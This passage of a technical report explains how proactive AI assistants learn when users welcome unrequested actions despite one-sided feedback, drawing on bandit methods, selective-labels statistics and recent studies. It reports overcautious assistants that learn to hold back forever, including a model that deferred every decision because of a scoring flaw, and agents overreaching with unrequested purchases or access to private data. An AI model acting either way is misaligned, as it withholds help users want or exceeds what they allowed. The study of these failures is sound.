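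Their remedy is a tunable version that subtracts λ times the expected information from the squared regret, instead of dividing the squared regret by the information. This makes the probability of acting depend on how much the assistant would learn, and it worked better on the third problem. But the subtraction can reduce the probability to exactly zero, so the assistant can still fall into the loop if λ is too small. For example, if the calendar's losses are rescaled so that an overreach counts as 1, as in the simulations, the Beta(3, 1) assistant never makes its first probe at λ = 0.05, the value Grant and Leslie judged most robust, but moves the first meeting with certainty at λ = 0.2.

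This failure is less likely when clashes vary, because the assistant may act on one that looks promising and thereby learn something about the others. In the simulations, a greedy rule that chose at random in one round out of ten sometimes beat all the more complex rules on the third problem, but at other times failed badly. Grant and Leslie connect this with research on bandit problems in which enough natural variation lets a greedy learner perform adequately without deliberate tests.

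Their proof that a practical, approximate version of Thompson sampling learns in the long run also requires such variation. It assumes that at least some minimum share of items calls for acting, whatever the user's true weights are. An assistant that meets only one kind of clash, with an estimate below 0.8, does not get such items.

### Pretending that the user said yes

Optimism, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling all require a measure of uncertainty, which is hard to get from a large neural network. Pacchiano and colleagues propose PLOT ("pseudo-labels for optimism"), a method that doesn't compute one. They apply it to bank lending, where a model can get stuck rejecting good applicants.

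PLOT trains a model on the accepted applicants and uses it to predict whether new applicants will repay. It randomly picks some of those the model would reject, adds them to the data as if they had repaid, and trains a second copy of the model. The bank then accepts an applicant if the second copy predicts repayment. One invented success hardly changes the prediction if the data contain many similar applicants who defaulted, but it may change the prediction from "reject" to "accept" if they contain few. The bank discards the invented label afterwards and stores the real outcome for each applicant it accepts.

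A version with simple counts shows how this works and how it can fail. One invented welcome raises the Beta(3, 1) assistant's estimate from 0.75 to 0.8, which is just enough to act. After one real refusal, an invented welcome raises the estimate only from 0.6 to about 0.67, and the assistant is stuck again. It would have to count the invented welcome five times to get back to 0.8. So Pacchiano and colleagues prove their guarantee for invented labels whose weight grows over time, although they kept the weight at 1 in their experiments.

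PLOT was tested on three public datasets, where the tasks were to predict who earns more than $50,000, who responds to a bank's marketing, and which handwritten digits are a 5. A correct acceptance scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and a rejection scored 0. Over 2,000 rounds of 32 cases each, PLOT was competitive with the other methods on all three datasets and did better on the digits. Its results also varied less between runs than those of a greedy rule or NeuralUCB, an optimistic method for neural networks.

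PLOT chose its probes better than chance. It was three to five times as likely to accept a case that the ordinary model had wrongly rejected as one it had rightly rejected, whereas random probing would be equally likely to accept either. But the evidence is limited to five runs per dataset and to losses of equal size. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5, a single invented label would change fewer decisions.

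The guarantee also assumes that every applicant's chance of repaying is clearly above or clearly below one half, and that applicants always come from the same population. In the calendar example, a user with a welcome rate of 0.78 would violate the first condition, and the second would fail if a new job changed the user's mix of meetings. Pacchiano and colleagues warn that the network might stop distinguishing the features that matter when conditions change, and then an invented label would not help.

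### Choosing which case to test first

Some learners can also limit their mistakes by choosing the order of their cases, as an employer might read every application before choosing whom to interview first. For this *self-directed* version of apple tasting, Devale and colleagues prove that, with consistent users, the number of mistakes over n cases can grow in only four ways, depending on the list of possible tolerance patterns.

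| What the list of patterns allows | Mistakes over n clashes |
|---|---|
| Sets of kinds of any size in which every combination could be welcome | Proportional to n |
| No such sets, but sets of any size in which the user might welcome none or just any one kind | About √n |
| Neither, but a learner with full feedback would still make an unlimited number of mistakes | Growing, but no faster than log n |
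| Neither, and a learner with full feedback would make a limited number | Constant |

The user who welcomes only one kind of initiative, unknown to the assistant, falls in the second row. A user who accepts any shift up to some limit falls in the last row, because each reaction also shows how that user would react to other shifts.

Suppose that on Monday an assistant finds five clashes in the coming week, which it could resolve by moving one meeting each, by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 24 hours respectively. As on the ladder of initiative, working up from the shortest shift leads to at most one refusal, while starting with the longest could lead to five. A calendar assistant rarely sees all its cases in advance, but it can often wait a few hours or days, which gives it some control over the order in which it handles them.

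The result also gives a reason to test common situations before rare ones that look similar. If the user's reaction to moving a weekly team meeting would show the assistant how to handle twenty later clashes, the assistant should learn that reaction early. The benefit is smaller with inconsistent users. Devale and colleagues find that the learner's regret with such users grows roughly as √n even when it chooses the order, unless the list is too rich to learn at all.

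### A per-user bandit for language-model agents

These rules come from theory and from standard datasets, but developers have begun to use similar ones with language models. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FABLE, a small program that learns how one user wants an agent to behave. It leaves the language model unchanged and chooses the instructions that the model receives with each request. In the main experiment, FABLE chose from 18 combinations of instructions, which covered whether the agent should use the earlier conversation, whether it should verify information or ask about missing details, and how full its answers should be.

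FABLE explores by Thompson sampling. It starts with a fixed score for each combination, based on sensible default behaviour minus a penalty for extra steps, and learns how far the user's preferences depart from that score. For each request, it samples a set of preferences from its current probability distribution and picks the combination that scores highest under them. Each reaction changes the estimates for every combination that shares a component with the one the user reacted to, so if a user dislikes being asked a question in one setting, FABLE becomes less likely to ask in others.

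The learning rule applies permissions and mandatory confirmations before it explores, so it never tests a forbidden action. A calendar assistant using this rule could not move a meeting to test the user's reaction if the user had turned that ability off, so it would learn nothing directly about whether the user might now welcome such moves.

FABLE learns from bandit feedback rather than one-sided feedback. Jin and colleagues assume that the agent receives a score between −1 and 1 after every request, whichever combination it used, so the score should fall if the agent holds back when the user wanted help.

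Whether a real assistant gets such a score depends on what its developers record when the user says nothing. Suppose they record 1 point for a welcome move, −4 for an unwelcome one, and 1 when the assistant holds back and the user doesn't complain. For the user who welcomes 95% of moves, moving a meeting then scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 on average, while holding back always scores 1. Even a rule that explores perfectly would learn to hold back. Scoring silence after holding back as 0, as in Grant and Leslie's rescaling, would avoid this.

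This problem didn't arise in Jin and colleagues' experiment, because a program computed every score. They used tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and gave each simulated user a preference for either concise answers or fuller explanations. The score combined task success with how well the answer's length suited the user. It did not measure whether users welcomed unrequested steps.

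After 20 learning tasks in each setting, FABLE's answers scored 0.717 for matching the preferred style, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.435 for the unmodified agent. Their task success rates did not reliably differ. Most of the improvement in style came from what FABLE knew about the user at the start. A version with the same initial information that never learned from feedback scored 0.693, while one that learned from feedback without the initial information scored 0.553.

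## Evidence of welcome that does not require overstepping

A probe shows the assistant how the user feels about a move, but in the calendar example the user loses 4 units whenever the move is unwelcome. Some evidence about the welcome rate can be gathered with less loss to the user. The user may later ask for the help that the assistant didn't give, or may have told it in advance what they want. Developers can also simulate the choice the assistant didn't make, or look at how other users reacted.

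### What a later request shows

Suppose the assistant holds back at 100 clashes, and after six of them the user asks it to move a meeting. Let v, the *voicing rate*, be the probability that a user who would have welcomed the move asks for it afterwards. The expected share of silences that lead to a request is then

p × v.

If an assistant stays silent 100 times and the user then asks for help six times, the requests fit two explanations equally well: a welcome rate of 0.6 with the user voicing one wish in ten, or a welcome rate of 0.06 with the user voicing every wish.

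| Share of wishes the user voices | Welcome rate that fits six requests | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | Hold back |
| 1 in 2 | 0.12 | Hold back |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | Hold back |
| 1 in 15 | 0.9 | Move |

More data of the same kind would not determine p. With 600 requests after 10,000 silences, the assistant would know more precisely that p × v is about 0.06, but p could still be anything from 0.06 to 1. Statisticians say that such data do not *identify* p. The same problem arises after the assistant acts if users object to only some unwelcome moves.

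Requests set a lower limit on p, which is at least about 0.06 here if everyone who asks for a move would also have welcomed it unasked. But requests alone would show that moving is the better choice only if the user asked after more than 80 of the 100 silences. Even the lower limit is doubtful, because someone who asks for a move might still have disliked finding it already done. If that is true of three of the six requests, the limit falls to 0.03.

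Requests are better for comparing welcome rates between situations than for measuring the rate in any one of them. Suppose the user makes six requests per 100 silences about client meetings and two per 100 about team meetings. If the voicing rate v is the same for both, the welcome rate is three times as high for client meetings, whatever the value of v, so a probe is more likely to succeed there. The comparison fails if people ask more readily about meetings that matter more to them, which seems likely.

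The assistant could also measure v by picking 20 of the 100 silences at random on Friday and asking, for each one, whether the user would have liked it to move the meeting. Twelve "yes" answers would put p at about 0.6 and v at about 0.1. The assistant could then estimate p from later requests by dividing the request rate by 0.1, but this multiplies the random error by ten. A count that averages six per 100 typically differs from that average by about 2.4, so the estimate of p would typically be off by about 0.24. A user with a welcome rate of 0.6 could easily appear to have a rate of 0.36 or 0.84.

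The voicing rate depends on whether people know what to ask for. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, point out that users of most AI agents must first recognise that the agent could help. One participant in their study was learning new material when the assistant offered to write her quiz questions. She took up the idea and used it repeatedly in the following days. If the idea was new to her, an assistant that waited for requests would have seen no sign that she wanted it.

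### Searching the record for missed help

The assistant in that study is Coco, a desktop program that watches the user's screen, mouse and keyboard and decides every few seconds whether to offer help. Each offer is a small pop-up with a short description and a button that reveals the full suggestion. Coco counts an offer as a success if the user engages with it and as a failure if the user rejects it. Shao and colleagues warn that learning from these reactions alone risks a "degenerate policy", in which the agent intervenes less and less often and so receives fewer signals. The cautious calendar assistant is the extreme case of this problem.

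Their remedy is to search the past for missed opportunities. A language model on the user's own computer rereads the record of their activity for signs that they needed help after Coco stayed silent, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to another AI tool. The model is instructed to count an opportunity only if at least three separate observations support it, the need was foreseeable at the time, and the help would have been worth an interruption. Its instructions also include the rule "Never infer a preference merely from silence". The model then finds the earliest silent moment at which Coco could have detected the need and relabels it as a mistake. Coco learns from these new labels and the reactions, either by rewriting a list of rules about the user in its prompt or by training a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA).

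If a calendar user moved meetings by hand after three clashes, such a search could raise the assistant's estimate of p without any probes. But doing a task by hand shows only that the user needed it done; they might not have welcomed help. One of the paper's authors also used Coco for a week. By the seventh day, it had learned to help this user fill gaps with new text but to stay silent when they were adding content they had already verified, which they preferred to do themselves.

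Shao and colleagues accept that the search finds possible opportunities, not confirmed preferences, and they rely on later reactions to correct it. This works when the search wrongly labels a silence as a mistake, because Coco then makes an unwelcome offer that the user can reject. But if the search overlooks a need, Coco makes no offer, so there is no reaction to correct the error. For example, a user who sits through the wrong meeting without touching the calendar leaves no record of the need for the search to find.

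Coco also treats an ignored offer as a rejection, although the pop-up disappears by itself and the user may never have seen it. This pushes Coco towards fewer offers, which the search has to offset.

Shao and colleagues tested adaptation on a larger scale with OSWorld-Persona, a benchmark they built from 108 recorded sessions of computer work. They described four users, or *personas*, and had a language model decide whether each would want help at a given moment. One persona hands over repetitive work whenever possible, while another prefers guidance to having the work done. Three models then predicted these decisions on 1,000 test cases, before and after adaptation. *Recall* is the share of real needs for which the model offered help, and the false-alarm rate is how often it offered help that the persona didn't need. *F1* combines recall with precision, the share of offers that the persona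 wanted. The figures are averages over the four personas and use the better of the two adaptation methods for each model.

| Model | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.17 → 0.49 | 0.19 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.43 | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.08 → 0.32 | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.04 → 0.22 |

Before adaptation, all three models made almost no offers. Afterwards they found two to four times as many of the needs. The smallest Qwen model's false-alarm rate rose fivefold, although Shao and colleagues call the rise in false alarms slight. That model's precision rose only from 0.42 to 0.48, so on average about half of its offers were still unwanted. With the calendar example's losses of 4 for an unwanted move and 1 for a missed one, acting at that precision would be much worse than never acting. But an unwanted pop-up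 probably does less harm than an unwanted move, so offers can have a lower threshold.

F1 makes the improvement look larger than it is. One persona wants help in 81% of the test cases and another in only 4%. Based on the counts for each persona, an assistant that always offered help would average an F1 of 0.44, about as good as the adapted Qwen models and better than the adapted Nemotron. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is better evidence that the models learned something. It rose from about 0.65 to about 0.78 with the best method. Never offering help would also score about 0.65, and always offering it would score 0.35.

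None of this tests the search for missed opportunities, so how much it contributes is unknown. On the benchmark, the models adapted to a training set with a correct label for every case, including those where they would have stayed silent, which this report calls full feedback. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't isolate the search either. One removes Coco's accumulated record of the user's activity, and the other has the model output only its decision, without first describing the screen and the user's aim. For the smallest Qwen model with the rewritten prompt, these changes lowered F1 from 0.48 to 0.39 and 0.30, respectively.

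In the user study, Coco did receive one-sided feedback. Ten people used it for a week in their everyday work. A thumbs-up counted as a hit, a thumbs-down or a dismissed offer as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a miss. The average F1 calculated from these events rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six users had an F1 of zero because Coco made no suggestion they found helpful. All six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

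Shao and colleagues caution that this measure may undercount misses, since people may want help without asking for it. The undercount affects both the level of F1 and its trend. F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. Suppose a user records five hits and five false alarms on both the first day and the last, but makes 30 requests, which count as misses, on the first day and only four on the last. F1 rises from 10/45, or 0.22, to 10/19, or 0.53, even though the offers haven't improved. The user may still want the help but have mostly stopped asking for it.

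That can't be the whole explanation for the six users who started at zero, because their scores could rise only if they received helpful suggestions. So Coco probably did improve for them. But the study lasted only a week and had no comparison group using a version without the search, or without any adaptation. The users may also have learned to see what Coco's suggestions were good for.

### What users say they want

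A direct question settles one clash, and in the calendar example the question is worth asking when it loses the user less than 0.8 units. A rule that the user sets in advance could settle many clashes at once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions. Yan calls these seven overreach, but here they count as initiative because the user might welcome them.

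One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group, of 35 people, set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule gives only a rough idea of the welcome rate. If a question loses the user 0.4 units, asking is the best choice for any rate between 0.4 and 0.9, so a user who wants the assistant to ask may be anywhere in that range. The rule is still valuable to a cautious assistant, because the assistant gets an answer at every clash.

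In Yan's study, the third group approved 67% of the unrequested actions that their rules referred back to them. This is a bad result for protection, which is Yan's concern, because users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. But it also suggests that people accept more initiative than they are willing to authorise in advance.

But the approval rates for the same seven actions were only 40% in the group that decided everything and 46% in the group with the model. An assistant that estimated p from approvals would therefore get different figures depending on how it asked. Yan can't say why the third group approved more, partly because its rate covers only the actions participants had chosen to be asked about.

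Participants' earlier answers also predicted their decisions poorly. Before the simulated day, they judged eight similar situations. In the group with rules, 56 of the unrequested actions that reached a participant matched a situation where the same person had answered "never". The participant approved 24 of them, or 43%. An assistant that took "never" to mean a welcome rate of zero would have been wrong, but it would still have been right not to act without asking, since 43% is far below 0.8. Clicking "allow" in a simulation also doesn't show that someone would have been glad to find the action already done.

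Broad categories may explain some of the "ask" rules. "Send or publish" included both phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which all 31 respondents approved, and posting publicly about the user's travels, which only 15 of 31 approved. In 66 of the 140 cases, the participant had answered a category's two earlier examples differently, and 53 of those 66 became "ask" rules. Similarly, a calendar user might find "never move meetings" too strict but be happy with "never move meetings with clients". But even for private information, where the user had requested none of the assistant's actions, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

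A stated preference is useful only if the assistant recalls it at the right moment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with four simulated users, who each had 99 sessions with an assistant over four simulated months. The users had preferences on 14 points, such as how far the assistant should act alone and how often it should make contact unprompted, and these could differ between work and personal life. They never named a preference but reacted when the assistant did something they disliked.

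Without memory, the assistants chose the user's preferred behaviour in 49.6% of the tests, compared with 45.2% for random choice. An assistant that kept a file of notes and read all of it each time reached 59.2%. Three systems that stored past messages or extracts from them, and retrieved whatever looked relevant, stayed at about 50%. When the correct preference was in the prompt, accuracy was at least 96% for every user and model. So the assistants could follow a preference stated in the prompt but rarely inferred one from months of reactions.

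In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder at work. All the systems had stored the objection, but none of the three retrieval systems returned it when the assistant next had to decide how much unprompted contact to make. One returned the reminder without the objection. With all three, the assistant chose a high level of contact, while the assistant with the file chose a low one.

The file caused a different problem. When a user's preferences differed between work and personal life, the assistant applied one setting to both in 27% of cases. A calendar assistant that extended an objection about work meetings to family appointments would not discover its mistake, because it would avoid acting on those appointments. Li and colleagues based their users on characters from television comedies, with names and places changed, so the results are stronger evidence about memory systems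 than about how real people react.

### Running the other choice in a simulation

A log records only what happened after the choice the assistant made, but in a simulation developers can go back and try a different one. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use software tools and talk to a simulated user. At each of 1,036 decision points, they copied the state of the environment once for every available type of action: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that type of action for one turn and then let it finish the task as usual. They scored the 3,115 resulting outcomes for success, interaction burden and serious errors.

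For the calendar, this would mean making two copies of Thursday, one with the meeting moved and one with it left alone. The assistant would then have full feedback, but only about the simulated user. Liu and colleagues score whether the agent completed its task, and it could do that in a way a real person would dislike. Holding back was also not one of the four actions.

The labels were unstable even with the agent's randomness set to zero. When Liu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points (48%). Averages were more reliable, since the same action did best overall each time. Branching could therefore help set a default for a whole class of situations, but a single branch is weak evidence about one clash.

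Running each branch only once can also favour the wrong action. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to choose between actions, partly by teaching it which action in each pair of branches had the better outcome. They prove that this part of the training can favour the action that wins more often, even if it is worse on average. In the calendar example, if p is 0.75, moving the meeting beats holding back by 1 unit in three out of four pairs of branches and loses by 4 units in the fourth. Moving it is 0.25 units worse on average, but a model trained only on these comparisons would favour it.

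The trained model improved the agents' scores on unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It helped only because it handed control back to the agent after proposing the same type of action three times in a row. When it controlled every turn on the development tasks, scores fell by 0.07. Serious errors increased wherever the paper reports them separately. The model also had not learned when to consult the user. It chose to ask at only 0.36% of decisions, and it never adjusted its choice correctly in 24 pairs of test cases where the missing fact was in the environment in one version and known only to the user in the other.

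In a second environment, a flaw in the procedure produced an extremely cautious model. Liu and colleagues had cut each branch off after a fixed number of turns to save computing time, but the environment's scoring program gave zero to any episode that did not end by itself. Handing the task to a human ended the episode, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The trained model chose it in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers traced the fault and drew no conclusion about their method. An assistant can evidently learn to step back every time because of a mistake in simulated feedback, just as it can because of missing feedback.

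Replaying old logs takes less work than branching but gives weaker evidence. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) label coding agents' past decisions using what happened next. They note that each log shows only what followed the actual decision, so their labels are informed judgements, not measured differences between two choices. Coco's search for missed opportunities has the same limitation.

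### Borrowing evidence from other users

An assistant has to make its first decisions about a new user without any history with them. Xuan and colleagues argue that mistakes at this stage are especially damaging to trust, so an assistant should start with what developers have learned from other people. In the calendar example, this information would set the prior, which would determine whether a myopic assistant ever moves a meeting.

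To avoid collecting logs from real users, Xuan and colleagues created 1,000 personas to match census data and had language models act out a week of daily activities for each, including reactions to a proactive assistant. They sorted the preferences that emerged into five categories: when the assistant may interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much control the user keeps, how the assistant should phrase things, and how its behaviour should change between settings. After training on these interactions, the assistant adapts to each real user on their own device by adjusting the model's internal activity in response to simple feedback, without retraining the model.

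In simulations, the trained assistant timed its interventions better than an untrained one. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort increased as it adapted over several sessions. These results support the approach as a starting point, but they don't show that the simulated population had the right welcome rates, because an assistant can do better than an untrained one even if its starting estimates are too low.

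A simulated user can react to any action, including one that no real assistant has tried, so this kind of population has no missing outcomes. But the reactions are a language model's guesses, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated behaviour depends on the model, the prompts and how researchers construct the personas. If the simulated users are more reluctant about client meetings than real users are, a myopic assistant may start in the same position as the Beta(3, 1) assistant and stay there.

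Logs from real users avoid the guesswork, but they reflect the choices of the assistants that collected them. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 users welcome 95% of meeting moves and the other half welcome 30%. Their assistants move 100 meetings for each user in the first group but stop after three for each user in the second. The log then contains 50,000 reactions from the first group and 1,500 from the second, and about 93% of the logged moves were welcome. The average welcome rate across users is 62.5%. An assistant that started with an estimate of 93% for each new user would move meetings even for the half who mostly don't want it. This is a case of *selective labels*, data that show an outcome only where the decision-maker acted.

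The error goes the other way in situations where the assistants held back. Suppose each of the 1,000 assistants leaves 100 client meetings alone, and users ask for a move after 6% of these silences. The company now has 100,000 cases and 6,000 requests. If its developers assume that nobody wanted help in the other 94,000 cases, they will conclude that the welcome rate is 0.06. As with a single user, it could equally be 0.6, but the sample is so large that the low figure looks certain. A new assistant that started with these counts as its prior, Beta(6,000, 94,000), would need about 370,000 welcome moves in a row before its estimate reached 0.8.

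A few random probes across many users would fill this gap. Probing 1,000 users once each would show the average welcome rate to within about two percentage points, and no user would lose more than 4 units. But it would not show how much users differ. If half of them welcomed 95% of moves and half welcomed 30%, about 62.5% of the probes would be welcome, the same as if every user welcomed 62.5% of moves. A second probe for each user would separate the two cases. Both probes would be welcome for about 50% of users in the divided population, but for only 39% if everyone had the same rate.

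Data from other users can also help the assistant estimate what share of wishes a user voices, which it can't learn from requests alone. If a survey showed that people typically voice about one wish in ten, six requests from a new user over 100 occasions when the assistant stayed silent would suggest a welcome rate of about 0.6. That is too low for the assistant to move meetings unasked, but high enough for it to start asking if each question leaves the user 0.4 units worse off. If this user actually voices every wish, the welcome rate is only 0.06, so the first few answers will probably all be "no" and the assistant can stop asking.

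## Measuring help that was never offered

A company's log doesn't record help its assistant never gave, so the company might judge the assistant by its *acceptance rate*, the share of its unrequested steps that users welcomed. Suppose an assistant noticed 1,000 scheduling clashes and moved a meeting in 200 of them, and users welcomed 180 of the moves. The acceptance rate is 90%, well above the action threshold of 0.8. But it covers only the 200 clashes the assistant chose to act on, presumably those where it was most confident.

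A more timid assistant could easily have a higher acceptance rate. If this one had moved only the 20 meetings it was surest about, and users had welcomed 19 of those moves, its rate would have been 95%. It would have avoided 19 overreaches, a gain of 76 units, but missed 161 more welcome moves, a loss of 161 units. Its users would have been 85 units worse off, regardless of what they wanted in the other 800 clashes.

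### Bounds on the welcome rate

The welcome rate over all 1,000 clashes depends on the 800 where the assistant held back. If users would have welcomed none of those moves, the total is 180 and the rate is 18%. If they would have welcomed all of them, the total is 180 + 800 = 980 and the rate is 98%. In general, if the assistant acts in a share a of cases and users welcome a share w of its acts, the welcome rate lies between

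a × w and a × w + (1 − a).

The width of this range is 1 − a, the share of cases in which the assistant held back. As with users' later requests, more data of the same kind would not settle the answer. For the assistant that moved only 20 meetings, the range is 1.9% to 99.9%, so it provides even less information about what users want, despite its better acceptance rate. Economists call this *partial identification*, because the data limit the answer to a range but don't show where in the range it lies.

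The missing reactions are an example of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017 using bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear for trial, so nobody finds out whether that person would have appeared if released.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people refused bail would not have reoffended. The acceptance rate for an assistant's offers has the same problem, because it leaves out every case where the assistant wrongly held back.

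### Assumptions that narrow the range

Liu, Molinari and Velez show that two assumptions together can replace a range with a single answer. The first is that outcomes are *missing at random*. For the calendar, this means that among clashes that look alike in the developers' records, users would welcome a move just as often where the assistant held back as where it acted. The second is *overlap*, meaning that the assistant had some chance of acting in every kind of situation.

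Both assumptions are doubtful here. The assistant may have held back because of something the developers' records leave out, such as an irritated tone in an email. And an assistant that simply compares its estimate with a threshold has no overlap, because it always makes the same choice for the same estimate.

A weaker assumption, that the assistant picks its moments at least as well as chance, is easier to defend. If it holds, the 800 clashes the assistant left alone were no more promising than the 200 where it acted, so users would have welcomed a move in at most 90% of them, or 720. This lowers the top of the range from 98% to 90% and leaves the bottom at 18%.

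Developers can learn more by running a more active version of the assistant alongside the cautious one. Suppose they randomly assign 1,000 clashes to each version. The active version moves 500 meetings and users welcome 400 of the moves, so the welcome rate across all 1,000 clashes is between 40% and 90%. Because the assignment was random, this range also applies to the cautious version's clashes, apart from sampling error.

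If the two versions differ only in their thresholds, the comparison also shows how users react to the active version's extra moves. The active version then acts wherever the cautious one would and at 300 more clashes. Users welcomed 400 − 180 = 220 of these extra moves, or 73%. The welcome moves gained 220 units and the other 80 lost 80 × 4 = 320, so the extra moves did more harm than good, even though the active version's overall acceptance rate is exactly at the 80% threshold. If users would also welcome at most 73% of moves at the remaining 500 clashes, the range for the overall welcome rate narrows to between 40% and 77%.

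| What the developers have or assume | Range for the welcome rate |
|---|---|
| The cautious version's log only | 18% to 98% |
| Also: the assistant picks its moments at least as well as chance | 18% to 90% |
| An active version on randomly assigned clashes | 40% to 90% |
| Also: the remaining clashes are no more promising than the extra 300 | 40% to 77% |

Records from earlier versions can help too. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) start with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of each missing outcome, then narrow it using cases that earlier models accepted. They assume that changing the model can shift these probabilities only by a limited amount. Suppose an earlier calendar assistant had moved meetings like the 800, and users had welcomed 70% of the moves. If the rate has since changed by at most ten percentage points, users would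 have welcomed between 480 and 640 of the 800 moves. The overall welcome rate is then between 66% and 82%.

The limit on change is needed because a model can influence the people it serves, which is what "performative" means in the paper's title. For example, users who know that the assistant never touches client meetings might schedule them more carefully, and the clashes that remain would then differ from the earlier ones.

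Retraining on observed outcomes alone can go badly wrong even when people's behaviour stays the same. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a small example. Translated to calendars, client meetings make up 90% of clashes and team meetings the other 10%, and users would welcome every move. The model has one adjustable weight, and increasing it raises the predicted chance that users will welcome moving a team meeting and lowers that chance for a client meeting. If the training data included every outcome, the best weight would be zero, and the model would treat both kinds alike. But the assistant moves only team meetings. Users welcome all of these moves, so its acceptance rate stays at 100%, but training on them pushes the weight to its maximum. The predicted chance that users will welcome moving a client meeting then falls as low as the model allows, although the assistant has never moved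 one.

### Choosing between two versions with few labels

Developers who only want to know which of two versions is better may not need the welcome rate. Suppose they have the log of 1,000 clashes and are considering a new version that would act at the same 200 clashes and at 50 more. Separate bounds on the two versions are almost useless because they overlap so much: the current version loses between 80 and 880 units, and the new one between 80 and 1,030.

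But at the 750 clashes where both versions would hold back, they lose the same amount whatever the user wanted, so only the other 50 affect the comparison. At each of those, the new version would do 1 unit better than the current one if its move were welcome and 4 units worse if it were unwelcome. In total, the new version does between 50 units better and 200 units worse.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) develops this idea for choosing among classifiers when researchers know only some of the correct labels. Comparing the candidates on the same missing labels gives tighter bounds than treating each one separately. The paper also gives a test for when the known labels are enough to make the choice, whatever the missing ones are. If the developers asked users about the 50 clashes one by one, they could reject the new version after 11 answers of "unwelcome", because those 11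 moves would lose 44 units and the other 39 could gain at most 39.

### Probing a random sample

All these ranges depend on assumptions or on running a second version. The company can estimate the missing welcome rate more directly by having the assistant act at a random sample of the clashes where it would otherwise hold back. Some learning rules use the same probes to improve later decisions.

Suppose the assistant probes 40 of the 800 clashes and users welcome 24 of the moves. The estimated welcome rate for the 800 is 24/40, or 60%. Its standard error is

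√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077,

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which is about 15 percentage points. So users would have welcomed a move at between 45% and 75% of the 800 clashes. Without the probes, the assistant would have missed roughly 360 to 600 welcome moves, with 480 as the best estimate. Adding the 180 welcome moves it did make puts the overall welcome rate at about 66%, with a range of 54% to 78%.

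The true rate was certain to lie between 18% and 98%. An interval like this one will miss it about one time in twenty, but is less than a third as wide. The 16 unwelcome probes lost users 64 units and the 24 welcome ones saved them 24, so the measurement left users 40 units worse off. Halving the margin of error would take 160 probes and leave users about 160 units worse off.

The calculation works only if the assistant picks which clashes to probe at random. If it probed the 40 that looked most promising, the 60% would describe those and not the other 760. The clashes need not all have the same chance of being picked, as long as the developers know the chance for each. The estimator that Liu, Molinari and Velez propose uses *inverse probability weighting*, which weights each observed case by 1 divided by its probability of being observed.

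Suppose 200 of the 800 clashes involved team meetings and 600 involved client meetings. The assistant probed each team meeting clash with a probability of 1 in 10 and each client meeting clash with a probability of 1 in 30, and it made 20 probes of each kind. Users welcomed 16 of the team meeting moves and 8 of the client meeting moves. Each welcome team meeting probe counts for 10 clashes and each welcome client meeting probe for 30, so users would have welcomed a move in an estimated 160 + 240 = 400 of the 800 clashes, or 50%. Dividing the 24 welcome probes by all 40 probes would give 60%, because team meetings make up half of the probes but only a quarter of the clashes.

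Weighting can't help where the probability of a probe is zero. If developers ruled out probes at 100 of the clashes because a mistake there would be serious, the welcome rate for those 100 could be anything from 0% to 100%. That would widen the range for the overall rate by ten percentage points.

### Putting a price on missed help

The *opportunity cost* of holding back is the number of missed moves multiplied by c_u. Here it is 480 × 1 = 480 units, with a range of 360 to 600, while the assistant's 20 overreaches lost only 80 units. Moving all 800 meetings would have been worse than holding back, because about 320 of the moves would have been unwelcome, for a loss of 1,280 units. Even at the top of the range, where users would have welcomed 75% of the moves, moving them all would have lost 800 units and holding back only 600.

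Asking would have been better than either. At 0.4 units per question, asking at all 800 clashes would have lost 320 units, less than the opportunity cost anywhere in the range.

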